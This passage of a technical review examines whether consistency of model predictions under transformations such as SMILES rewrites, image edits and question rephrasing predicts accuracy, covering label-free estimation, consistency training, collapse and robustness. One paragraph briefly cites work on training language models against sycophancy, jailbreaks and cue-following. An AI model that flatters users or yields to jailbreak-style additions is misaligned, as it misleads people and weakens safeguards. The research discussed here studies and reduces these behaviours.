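For the text tasks, Ng and colleagues fitted the straight line to other models' accuracies on the same test data, which requires labels. A tester who has those labels could measure the new model's accuracy directly. Ranking models by the majority share needs no labels, so τ better indicates what the method can do in practice. However, a good ranking does not guarantee a good estimate of accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the majority share ranked about 79% of pairs of models correctly, but the accuracies predicted from it were wrong by 31 percentage points on average.

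For each task, the table uses a transformation that worked well. On images of digits, random combinations of image edits gave a τ of 0.64, while erasing patches gave −0.14 and flipping and cropping gave −0.32, probably because these edits often make the digit unreadable. Ng and colleagues propose checking a transformation without labels by measuring whether it makes the model's output probabilities much flatter. Erasing patches and flipping and cropping flattened them far more than the other transformations did.

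One copy of each review ranked the models almost as well as a hundred, but the ranking became noisier as Ng and colleagues cut the test set from 2,000 reviews to ten. On sentence pairs from clinical notes, a much larger distribution shift, τ fell to between 0.46 and 0.54 for RoBERTa with the three better transformations, and to between 0.08 and 0.25 for the CNNs. When they ranked CNN and RoBERTa models together on ordinary sentence pairs, ATC did better than the majority share, whichever transformation they used.

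### Data on which the link fails

Ng and colleagues expected the method to fail far from the training data. To see how, they trained 200 small networks to tell whether points lie inside or outside a sphere in 16 dimensions, using only points near its north pole. Near the pole, more consistent networks were more accurate. This correlation disappeared at about 45° from the pole and was negative beyond that. Far from its training data, a network may give the same answer everywhere and so look perfectly consistent.

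Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) later ran an independent test on real data in *ODP-Bench*, using 1,444 models, 29 shifted data sets and ten label-free methods. They applied the majority share to the 27 image data sets. Its rank correlation with accuracy exceeded 0.7, their threshold for an effective method, on 15 of those sets and was negative on four.

| Test data | What changed | Majority share | ATC |
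|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic style | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-A | Pictures selected to be difficult | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Year and region | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DomainNet | Style, with six kinds of picture | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds | −0.19 | 0.22 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | Source of the slides | −0.51 | 0.30 |
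| RxRx1 (cell images) | Laboratory batch | −0.54 | 0.98 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Patient group | −0.79 | 0.05 |

For Waterbirds, CheXpert and a set of celebrity portraits, the test data were the subgroup on which models do worst. In the portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, so a model can learn to judge hair colour partly by sex. Yu and colleagues report that such models confidently label blond men as not blond. Shifting or flipping a portrait does not change the man's sex, so the model can give the same wrong answer for every copy. A model that relies more on this shortcut may therefore be more consistent but less accurate on the subgroup, which would explain a negative correlation.

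Yu and colleagues checked whether small subgroups were themselves the problem by testing one class of object at a time in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings. These subsets have no comparable shortcut, and the majority share's correlation with accuracy stayed between 0.76 and 0.85. This supports shortcuts as the explanation for the results of the three subgroup tests. It doesn't explain the results on tissue slides or cell images, which may have a different cause, such as transformations unsuited to microscope pictures.

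The evidence for some of the negative correlations is also weak. CheXpert and Waterbirds each had 30 models, made from two kinds of network, three ways of pretraining and five random starts. Even if the models were unrelated, a correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 could easily arise by chance, so the Waterbirds result is compatible with no link. The CheXpert correlation is outside that range, but it may depend on differences between only six types of model.

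Lee and colleagues still describe the majority share as robust on shifted data where other methods fail. Their description fits the ImageNet-A results, but on the cell and satellite images, ATC ranked the models almost perfectly while the majority share did not. These studies also don't cover large generative models. The most capable text model that Ng and colleagues tested was RoBERTa, released in 2019.

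### Whether the choice of models creates the link

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that if a pool of models differs in only a few training settings, accuracy and consistency may correlate because those settings affect both. They therefore varied several settings, but one was label noise, which means replacing some training labels with random ones. Label noise makes a model less accurate and, by their account, less consistent. They found that they needed label noise in most experiments to get a wide enough range of accuracies.

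The two highest R² values that Ng and colleagues report, 0.97 and 0.94, come from RoBERTa pools with label noise. Label noise can't fully explain these values, because the CNN pool for sentence pairs also had it and reached only 0.58, while the small-photograph classifiers reached 0.90 without it. Ng and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's results to its pretraining, during which it may already have learned to ignore changes that preserve meaning.

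A wide range of models also makes a correlation look stronger. On blurred pictures and ImageNet-A, 83 of Deng and colleagues' 150 models were less than 20% accurate. Most of the models trained only on ImageNet formed a scattered group at the bottom, and the models trained on more data formed the line above them. EI would be less useful for choosing among models within one of these groups than the overall correlation suggests. In Ng and colleagues' results, however, the ranking held within groups. τ was 0.76 for ImageNet classifiers with standard training and 0.72 for all ImageNet classifiers.

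An earlier competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, tried to remove the effect of training settings. Entrants had to devise a measure that predicts the gap between a network's training and test accuracy. The organisers scored each measure by conditional mutual information, which is how much information it gives about the gap once the training settings are known. *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021) describes the second-placed entry, which altered training images and added a penalty whenever the predicted class changed. The penalty was larger for mild alterations, such as a mirror flip, on which a good network should not fail.

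Aithal and colleagues set the penalties by trial and error. Their three reported versions scored 33.7, 40.9 and 41.8 on the public set of networks, but only 9.2, 9.3 and 10.6 on the hidden set. Consistency therefore carried some information that the training settings did not, but far less on networks they had not used to tune the measure. The competition's test data resembled its training data, so the result is not evidence that consistency does or doesn't predict accuracy on shifted data.

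For someone who already has an ordinary labelled test set, the relevant comparison is with accuracy on that set. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that accuracy on familiar data correlates strongly with accuracy on shifted data. If consistency merely identifies models that are good in general, it adds nothing to a test that the developer has already run. Let c be consistency, s accuracy on shifted data and o ordinary test accuracy. The correlation between c and s that remains after allowing for o is

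r(c,s | o) = (r(c,s) − r(c,o) r(s,o)) / √((1 − r(c,o)²)(1 − r(s,o)²)).

If consistency correlates at 0.92 with accuracy on shifted data, and ordinary accuracy correlates at 0.95 with both, then controlling for ordinary accuracy reduces the first correlation to 0.18. Deng and colleagues do not report this calculation, so their high correlations don't show how much EI would add to ordinary accuracy as a predictor. The comparison with ATC offers indirect evidence, because ATC uses ordinary labelled data. In Yu and colleagues' results, the majority share did better than ATC on ImageNet-A and the artistic renderings but worse on sketches (0.85 against 0.96). This suggests that the majority share contains information that ATC lacks on some shifts.

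### Why invariance can help a model generalise

There is a theoretical reason to expect a connection. Zhu, An and Huang (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, start from the idea that an invariant model has fewer distinct examples to fit. If 50,000 training pictures were all rotated copies of 50 originals, a rotation-invariant network would in effect see only 50 pictures. They call the size of the smallest subset from which the transformations can recover the whole training set the sample covering number, N. For n training examples and models whose outputs lie between −B and B, they prove that

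complexity ≤ 24B √(N/n).

Complexity here means empirical Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models could fit random labels. The lower it is, the less test error can exceed training error.

By definition, this complexity never exceeds B, so the bound is informative only if N is less than n/576. For 50,000 pictures, N must be at most 86. Real photographs are rarely exact rotations of one another, so for rotation N usually equals n and the bound is uninformative. Zhu and colleagues therefore prove a second version for models whose outputs change only gradually with the input, which allows one picture to represent others that are close to one of its transformed copies.

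Both results limit the gap between training and test error, not the test error itself. A network that answers "cat" to everything has no gap on average, because it is equally bad on both sets. Zhu and colleagues state that an invariant model also needs a low training error, and their experiment shows why. They trained a network on pictures of three-dimensional objects and added a penalty for giving different outputs when the viewpoint changed. The table reports worst-case consistency over the changes of view.

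| Weight of the penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 91.8% | 8.2 | 62.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 93.9% | 6.1 | 83.1% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 94.7% | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 93.6% | 2.1 | 89.2% |
| 100 | 92.9% | 91.9% | 1.0 | 89.8% |

Consistency rose at every step and the gap shrank, as the theory suggests. Test accuracy rose, then fell back to where it had started because the network could no longer fit its training data. The networks in the top and bottom rows are almost equally accurate, although their consistency differs by 28 percentage points.

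### Why no label-free score works for every shift

The theory of Zhu and colleagues assumes that test data resemble training data. Garg and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift, even with complete knowledge of the labelled training data and the new inputs. The tester must also assume enough about the shift to determine how the correct labels depend on the new inputs.

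An example shows the difficulty. Suppose a program diagnoses flu in every patient with a cough and in nobody else. In the old data, half the patients cough. Flu is present in 90% of the patients who cough and 30% of the rest, so the program is right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, which makes it right for 80% overall. In the new data, only a quarter of the patients cough, and nobody has tested them for flu.

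If flu is as likely as before among patients with a cough and among those without one, the program's accuracy is now 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 70% = 75%. This is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and answers does not. Alternatively, flu may have become rarer, falling from 60% of patients to 20%, while flu patients and other patients cough as often as they did before. This is a label shift, and a quarter of patients would again have a cough. The program is then right for 75% of flu patients and 87.5% of the others, or 85% overall. The unlabelled records are identical in the two cases, so any score calculated from them and the program's predictions, including a consistency score, is identical too.

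The lower bound that disagreements place on the error rate holds under any shift, provided that the transformation preserves the right answer. Estimating the error rate requires the further assumption that consistency and accuracy are related on the new data as they were elsewhere. Garg and colleagues object to methods that learn this relationship from other labelled test sets, because the relationship can differ considerably between kinds of shift. Their own method, ATC, also needs an assumption, and they acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts.

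### Averaging predictions for one molecule

A correlation between models' average scores does not establish that consistency can identify which individual predictions are wrong. For numerical predictions, a simple identity separates the errors that consistency can reveal from those it cannot. Let f₁ to f_n be the predictions for n versions of an input, f̄ their average and y the right answer. Then

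average of (f_k − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f_k − f̄)².

The last term is the spread between versions, which a tester can measure without labels. The term before it is the squared error of the average prediction. If a model predicts boiling points of 70 °C and 90 °C for two spellings of ethanol, which boils at about 78 °C, the squared errors are 64 and 144, which average 104. The average prediction, 80 °C, has a squared error of 4, and the other 100 comes from the spread.

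Bjerrum found a much smaller benefit on real data. For the network trained on many strings per molecule, averaging the predictions for all of a test molecule's strings raised R² from 0.66 to 0.68 and lowered the typical error from 0.55 to 0.52 standard deviations of the measured values. The squared error fell from about 0.30 to 0.27, so the spread between strings accounts for only about a tenth of it, and averaging cannot remove the rest.

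Based on the same figures, the typical spread is about 0.18, roughly a third of the typical error, so a chemist who used it as an error bar would be far too confident. The spread might still be larger for the molecules that the network gets most wrong, which would make it useful for ranking predictions by reliability. Bjerrum did not test this. The improvement in R² is also uncertain because the test set had only 71 molecules.

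### Asking a language model again

Chen, Hong and Madireddy (2024), in *Question Rephrasing for Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 chemistry questions and then replaced the SMILES string in each with another for the same molecule. They used the replacement that GPT-4 rated easiest to interpret, which should have made the test milder. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting reaction products still fell from 25% to 7%, so at least 18% of its answers must have changed. On yes-or-no questions about molecular properties, accuracy fell from 71% to 53% for one set of toxicity questions but rose by one percentage point for questions about whether a compound can enter the brain.

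These are changes in average accuracy. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether an answer that changes under rewriting is more likely to be wrong. To predict errors on individual questions, they used the entropy of several answers to exactly the same prompt, which is zero when all the answers match and rises as they vary more. They measured how well entropy identifies wrong answers with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

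For reactions with the original strings, GPT-4's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the number of repeats. With rewritten strings, GPT-3.5's AUC was 1.00, but it was right on only about four questions in 100, so that figure depends on very few correct answers. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's AUC was only 0.55 to 0.77. One likely reason for the lower AUC is that a model can predict many different wrong reaction products, but it can easily repeat the same wrong yes-or-no answer.

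Chen and colleagues asked each yes-or-no question five times, and their published averages imply that GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer all five times on at least 8% of the toxicity questions. The entropy of the five answers is 0 if they all agree, 0.50 if one differs from the rest, and higher if two do. The average entropy on these questions was 0.105, so at most 21% of them can have received mixed answers, but GPT-4 was wrong on 29%. A user who trusted unanimous answers would have accepted all the errors it repeated five times.

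Newer models make fewer mistakes than these older ones, but a signal taken only from a model's own outputs can still miss the errors that remain. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) examines systems that classify a picture from many random crops and use the entropy of the model's output to decide which crops to rely on. In cases where a better choice of crop could still improve accuracy, entropy did no better than chance with either of the two image encoders tested. Ranking the crops by how much of the picture each one contains, which the software already records, raised accuracy on a standard benchmark of 15 data sets.

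## Consistency that was trained in or built in

The evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes mostly from networks that were not trained to do well on a consistency test. Developers can also raise the score directly by training the network on augmented data, penalising it when its outputs for two versions of an input differ, or converting every version to the same form before it reaches the network. The last method guarantees a perfect score, even for a network that has learned nothing.

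### Training on augmented data

For molecules, the training software writes a new random SMILES string each time it reaches a molecule and keeps the label unchanged. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

ℓ(f(T(x)), y),

where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. No part of this formula compares two predictions. Predictions for two strings become similar only because training pulls both towards the same label, so they can still differ on new molecules.

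*State-of-the-Art Augmented NLP Transformer models for direct and single-step retrosynthesis* (2020) tests models that predict which starting materials would produce a given molecule. A model trained only on canonical strings was right on 40.9% of a canonical test set, but on only 23.3% and 18.4% of two augmented versions of that set. Adding one random string per molecule to the training data raised accuracy on the canonical strings to 43.7%, and adding more strings brought no further improvement.

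*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) measured how fine-tuning on random SMILES strings affects consistency. Its MIST models first learn from unlabelled SMILES strings and are then fine-tuned to predict a particular property, such as the energy of a molecule's highest occupied electron orbital. `C=CCC` and `CCC=C` represent the same molecule, but a model fine-tuned only on unaugmented strings predicted clearly different energies for them. Fine-tuning on random strings removed much of the difference. In tests on simple chain molecules of up to 25 carbon atoms, with up to 100 strings each, it either reduced the coefficient of variation of the predictions or left it about the same. It did not make the models less accurate.

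Augmentation seems to have much less effect during pretraining. In *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, Sieben and Zimmermann (2026) pretrained models on about 12 million molecules by having them fill in hidden parts of strings. Some models saw the same canonical strings repeatedly and others saw new random ones, but their accuracy on later tasks hardly differed. They also trained a classifier to tell the embeddings of original strings from those of rewritten ones, which would be impossible if the embeddings reflected only the molecule. Augmented pretraining made the models only slightly more robust to rewriting, probably because the correct symbol to fill in depends on how the string is written, so the training rewards models for representing the spelling. In property prediction, all strings for a molecule have the same correct answer.

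### A penalty for differing outputs

Consistency training compares the outputs explicitly. At each step, the software transforms an input, runs the network on both versions and adjusts the weights to reduce

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ d(f(x), f(T(x))).

The first term is the usual loss. In the second, d is a distance between the two outputs, such as the squared difference or the symmetric KL divergence, KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p). The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

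Suppose a network classifies pictures as "dog" or "cat", and for a picture of a dog it gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the copy. The symmetric KL divergence is 0.54. It falls to zero whenever the two probabilities match, whether at 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1, so only the first term of the loss favours the right answer.

Some methods use no labels, which is how *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same with and without irrelevant additions to a prompt, such as leading questions. This made the model less susceptible to such additions. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two smaller language models to ignore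 hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, as expected when the penalty doesn't depend on which answer is right.

### Collapse

A network can reduce the penalty to zero by giving the same output for every input, a failure called collapse. The label term usually discourages collapse, but how strongly depends on the task. The loss ℓ is often the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class. If two classes are equally common, the best constant output has an average loss of 0.69. If 92.4% of the labels are "no", the best constant output gives "no" a probability of 92.4% and has an average loss of 0.27. On that second task, a network with a label loss of 0.20 and an output distance of 0.05 could lower its total loss by collapsing if λ were above about 1.4.

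Hernández-García and colleagues used a penalty that makes collapse harder. It is the average distance between the network's internal activity on copies of the same picture, divided by the average distance for all pairs of pictures in the training batch. Shrinking all the distances together doesn't reduce this ratio, and if every picture produces the same activity, the ratio is 0/0. The penalty made most of the internal layers more stable. Accuracy was 92.2% with the penalty and 91.5% without it, and training took about 10% longer with it.

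### Invariance by construction

Let c be a program that converts any SMILES string to its canonical form, and let g(x) = f(c(x)) be a network that reads only the result. If T rewrites the string without changing the molecule, then

g(T(x)) = f(c(T(x))) = f(c(x)) = g(x).

The network f can be anything, including one with random weights. Similarly, if a developer averages a network's outputs over all four quarter turns of a picture, another quarter turn only reorders the four terms, so the average stays the same.

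Canonicalising the input to Bjerrum's network trained only on canonical strings would raise its R² on other strings from 0.26 to 0.56 and make its predictions perfectly consistent. But Bjerrum's other network, trained on many strings per molecule, reached 0.66 even though its predictions varied with the string. A consistency test would therefore rank the less accurate network first.

The choice of string also doesn't affect models that read a molecule's graph of atoms and bonds, like the graph network in the AMORE test. It doesn't affect models that use fingerprints either, which are lists of numbers that record which small groups of atoms a molecule contains. Sieben and Zimmermann gave a standard machine-learning method either fingerprints alone or fingerprints with 217 calculated molecular descriptors. Each version gives the same prediction for every string of a given molecule, so their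 consistency scores are equal. However, the version with descriptors had the best overall results on 64 data sets, while the fingerprint-only version did poorly on tasks such as predicting solubility.

### SMILES strings and systematic names

Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, studied consistency between two very different notations, SMILES and the IUPAC names that chemists build according to international rules. For example, `CC(C)O` in SMILES is propan-2-ol in IUPAC. They paired the two notations for each molecule and set three tasks: predicting the product of a reaction, working back from a product to its starting materials, and predicting properties.

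Yan and colleagues first tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3 Opus and other models of the time on 300 reactions. After chance agreement was subtracted, each model's predictions from the two notations matched in at most 1% of cases. The researchers conclude that the models have not learned that the notations are equivalent.

That figure depends partly on how well the models translate between the two notations. Yan and colleagues compared answers in the same notation, so for one answer in each pair the model had to read one notation and write the other. They measured accuracy only with the same notation for input and output. A model that could not translate could therefore predict every product correctly in the accuracy test and still have a consistency of zero. In a separate test, o3-mini translated only 0.3% of molecules correctly between the notations.

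Translation has improved unevenly since then. *Chem-R* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro converted 33% of IUPAC names to SMILES correctly but only 1% of SMILES strings to names. A small model trained specially for chemistry scored 47% and 51%. In *ChemInsight* (2026), models convert between 29.4% and 56.6% of common names to SMILES, and between 44.5% and 78.8% to IUPAC names. Current models would therefore probably score above 1% on the reaction test. However, *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026), which tests models on 896 molecules by common name, IUPAC name and SMILES, still finds that accuracy depends on which of the three the question uses.

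Yan and colleagues then trained three smaller models, GPT-2, Mistral 7B and CodeT5, on paired data, with and without a symmetric KL penalty. For reactions, computing the penalty exactly would require summing over every possible output string, so they estimated it from sampled outputs. With the penalty, 46 of the 300 test reactions changed from inconsistent to consistent and six changed the other way. More than half of the 46 were complicated reactions, for which the model often replaced two different wrong products with the same wrong product. When the model had been right from one notation and made only a minor mistake from the other, the penalty could correct the mistake. Overall accuracy on reactions hardly changed, but among reactions that the models got wrong from both notations, the share of identical answers rose.

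The results for yes-or-no properties show how a model can score high on consistency without any skill. SIDER covers drug side effects, and ClinTox covers toxicity in clinical trials. The table gives percentages. The last column follows from the equation e + e′ = (1 − C) + 2B, and the rows for a constant answer follow from the published chance baselines.

| Task and model | Consistency | Adjusted consistency | Accuracy, SMILES | Accuracy, names | Both wrong |
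|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDER, GPT-2 | 61.3 | 6.2 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 21.8 |
| SIDER, GPT-2 with penalty | 77.7 | 22.6 | 55.7 | 65.7 | 28.2 |
| SIDER, Mistral | 98.3 | 43.2 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 33.7 |
| SIDER, constant answer | 100 | 44.9 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
| ClinTox, Mistral | 100 | 14.1 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 7.6 |
| ClinTox, constant answer | 100 | 14.1 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 7.6 |

Mistral had no consistency penalty in these rows. It scored almost the same as a program that always gives the more common answer, so it had probably learned to do roughly that. Subtracting chance agreement does not reveal this, because Yan and colleagues calculated chance from label frequencies and not from each model's own answers. By their formula, a model that always gives the same answer gets the highest possible adjusted score.

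For GPT-2 on SIDER, the penalty reduced disagreements from 38.7% to 22.3% of questions. The share of questions with both answers right rose by about 10 percentage points, and the share with both wrong rose by about 6.

A version of GPT-2 that started from random weights may have collapsed completely. On ClinTox, the penalty raised its consistency from 99.2% to 100%, but its accuracy from names fell from 93.2% to 92.4%, the score a model would get by giving every molecule the same answer. The test set has only 131 molecules, so the difference amounts to one changed answer. The published figures also appear to come from single runs. Mistral's 100% on ClinTox, for instance, has a reported spread of 4.8 points between runs, which would be impossible if 100% were the average.

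### Are consistency and accuracy independent?

Yan and colleagues call consistency and accuracy "orthogonal", meaning that improving one does not in itself improve the other. To test this, they trained GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds and compared each model's accuracy with its "false consistency", which is how often its answers matched on reactions it got wrong from both notations. They found little relationship, with a slope of 0.08 without the penalty and −0.29 with it.

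But false consistency leaves out the reactions that the model gets right from both notations, and accuracy raises consistency through those reactions. Models that differ only in their seeds are also likely to have similar accuracies, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

The disagreement bound rules out complete independence. If a and a′ are the accuracies on the two versions, the bound can be rearranged as

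C ≥ a + a′ − 1.

A model that is right 90% of the time from each of two notations must give matching answers at least 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a model with a consistency of 20% cannot have an average accuracy above 60%. If both accuracies are 50% or less, the answers need never match. This may be why reasoning models such as o1-preview were more accurate on reactions than the other general models without being much more consistent.

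When Yan and colleagues increased GPT-2's training data from about 80,000 to a million examples, both accuracy and overall consistency improved substantially on the two reaction tasks, but false consistency improved much less.

Their results do support the narrower claim that a penalty can raise consistency with little gain in accuracy. Across the three models and four yes-or-no tasks, the penalty raised 13 of the 24 accuracy figures, lowered seven and left four unchanged. The average gain was 1.3 percentage points, and about half of it came from one figure, Mistral's accuracy at predicting from SMILES whether a compound can enter the brain. The penalty sometimes worsened predictions from the better notation. When CodeT5 predicted solubility, the penalty cut its mean squared error from 5.4 to 3.6 when the input was a name, but doubled it from 0.9 to 1.8 when the input was SMILES.

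### When a penalty helps

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* compares networks trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures with and without a KL penalty. The researchers tested each network on the worst of 775 rotations and shifts of each test picture. The penalty raised this worst-case accuracy from 58.3% to 73.5% on small photographs in ten classes and from 82.6% to 90.7% on photographs of house numbers. On unaltered pictures, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 89.3% for the ten-class photographs and rose from 94.0% to 96.2% for the house numbers. The researchers used the test pictures to choose the penalty's weight, λ, so the gains in worst-case accuracy are probably slightly too high.

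They also prove that the network with the lowest worst-case loss has the lowest possible loss on ordinary pictures if four conditions hold. Training data must be unlimited, and the network must be able to represent every invariant function. The label probabilities must be the same for all versions of a picture, and no picture may count as a version of two different originals. Small rotations of house numbers roughly satisfy the last two conditions, but rotations large enough to turn a 6 into a 9 do not.

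Wang, Huang and colleagues trained five networks to read handwritten digits and tested them on rotations of up to 60°. Among pictures of the same digit, their invariance score measures how often those with the most similar outputs are rotated copies of the same original. Four of the networks had between 99.0% and 99.4% accuracy on upright digits, but their invariance scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.93. The scores and worst-case accuracy ranked all five networks in the same order, including the two trained with a penalty for inconsistency. The score therefore remained useful after deliberate training for consistency, at least for measuring robustness to the same rotations.

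For molecules, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, combine a reward for consistency with a guard against collapse. They give a model the beginnings of three strings, such as `CCO`, `C(C)O` and `CCC`, and continue all three with `CC`. The first two describe the same molecule and the third a different one. As the model reads the shared ending, training makes its internal states for the first two strings more similar. It also adds the penalty

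max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + m),

where s⁺ is the similarity between the states for the two equivalent strings, s⁻ is the similarity between the first string and the different molecule, and the margin m is 0.10. If the model's states all became identical, both similarities would be 1 and the penalty would be 0.10. A collapsed model therefore can't reduce this penalty to zero.

Wang, Dou and colleagues adapted the method to predict six molecular properties and compared it with training on random strings alone. SIGMA had better average results on all six, but only the gains for solubility and lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat) were statistically clear. The typical error fell from 1.013 to 0.970 for solubility and from 0.758 to 0.722 for lipophilicity. The variation between two strings for the same molecule fell on every task, by 0.2% to 44.9%. In a separate experiment on generating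 molecules, SIGMA improved the results, while a symmetric KL penalty on the outputs did not. The weak accuracy gains that Yan and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect their choice of penalty.

Training without labels can also improve accuracy. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes a method that gives a language model the same question in several wordings and trains it towards the majority answer. On 11 data sets, this raised agreement and the average F1 score, a measure of correctness, including for wordings not used in training.

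Training a model towards its majority answer can help or hurt, depending on how often its individual answers are right. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question in three wordings, and each answer has an independent 70% chance of being right. The majority is then right 78% of the time. If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35% of the time, so training towards it would make the model worse. Yan and colleagues' results on reactions fit this pattern. Greater agreement corrected minor mistakes but left the model wrong on many difficult reactions.

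### Reading the score of a model trained for consistency

When a model gives different answers to equivalent inputs, at least one is wrong, however the developer trained the model. Yan and colleagues raised GPT-2's consistency on reactions from 14.7% to 23.0% by first training it to translate between SMILES and IUPAC names. Even at 23.0%, at least 38.5% of its answers must be wrong on average. A low score after such training is therefore still evidence of errors, and it also shows that the training did not achieve its aim.

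When a model has been trained to be consistent, a high score shows that the training worked for the transformations tested, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same score from a model without that training. The correlations between consistency and accuracy may not hold for models trained this way, as Deng and colleagues found for some networks with strong augmentation. The score also does not show whether the model is consistent under other transformations.

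If the developer built in the invariance, the test only checks that the software works. For instance, it might show that a canonicalisation program gives two different results for the same molecule. To learn about the network itself, the tester has to bypass the program and give the network the rewritten strings directly.

A tester can detect complete collapse without labels by counting how often the model gives each answer. If it predicts "no" for all 131 molecules in ClinTox, its perfect consistency is not evidence of robustness. But a model that gives varied answers can still be consistently wrong, like the one that predicts boiling points by counting atoms.

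## Consistent under one change, brittle under another

A model that keeps its predictions under one transformation may change them under another that looks no more severe. A consistency score covers only the transformations tested, so even a model with a perfect score can be highly sensitive to others.

### What one kind of change can constrain

Take a network that reads two numbers, x and y. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever y is above −1, and the network gives "yes" the probability

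p = 1 / (1 + e^(−50y)).

At x = 3 and y = 0.05, p is 0.92. Changing x by any amount leaves p at 0.92, so agreement is perfect and EI is high. But tests that change only x cannot reveal that lowering y by just 0.1 drops p to 0.08, which makes the network answer "no" although the right answer is still "yes".

Real inputs have far more than two numbers. Let s be the raw score from which a network derives its answer, and δ a small change to the input. The score then changes by about ∇s · δ, where ∇s lists how strongly s changes with each input number. A very small rotation moves the pixel values of a given picture in one direction, so testing it constrains ∇s only in that direction. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so perfect consistency under ten such transformations would constrain at most ten directions around each picture and leave more than 150,000 unconstrained.

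This argument shows only that consistency under one change need not carry over to another. Training shapes a network's response in all directions at once, so stability in one direction may come with stability in others. Researchers have to test whether it does.

### From one distortion to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of the network ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 16 classes, such as dog, car and chair. Each copy trained on a single kind of distortion and classified images with that distortion more accurately than human observers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The improvement rarely carried over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, but a network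 trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at about chance level on uniform noise.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight distortions, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. The networks reached high accuracy on all eight, but only 11 to 14% on the omitted noise. Chance is 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The uniform-noise images were also greyscale and had only 30% of their original contrast, but training had included greyscale and low-contrast images, so the noise itself probably caused the failure.

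These experiments measured accuracy, but such large drops also imply low consistency between predictions on the original pictures and on the distorted ones. Predictions on the distorted copies can still be highly consistent with each other. ResNet-152, trained on ordinary photographs, classified almost all pictures with strong uniform noise as "bottle". A tester who made ten such noisy copies of a dog picture and computed the majority share, which compares the copies' predictions only with each other, would have found nearly perfect agreement.

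Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, examined how much the similarity between two changes matters. They combined nine basic image changes into 512 training schemes, trained a network with each, and tested the networks on 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and fog. To compare changes, they used the last hidden layer of a separate network. Let φ(t) be the average movement of that layer's activity when change t alters a picture. The distance from a training scheme A to a corruption c is

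d(A, c) = min ‖φ(a) − φ̄(c)‖,

where the minimum runs over sampled changes a from the scheme, and φ̄(c) is the average over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest sample because networks learn from rare examples. In one experiment, errors on one kind of noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6. None of the schemes included motion blur, but schemes with geometric changes reduced errors on blurred pictures, while colour changes did not help. This is probably because some schemes overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which looks like blur.

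Mintun and colleagues next created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark. They adjusted their strength so that a network with ordinary training had about the same error rate on the new set (57.7%) as on ImageNet-C (58.1%). The table shows how many percentage points each of five training methods took off those error rates.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
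|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, and AugMix, which overlays several common changes, performed almost equally on the old benchmark. On the new one, AugMix kept more than half its advantage, while Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it. In a parallel test on small photographs, Patch Gaussian raised the error on one of the new corruptions from 42.9% to 59.5%.

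Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new set, so the set was not simply harder. The gains that remained were uneven. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

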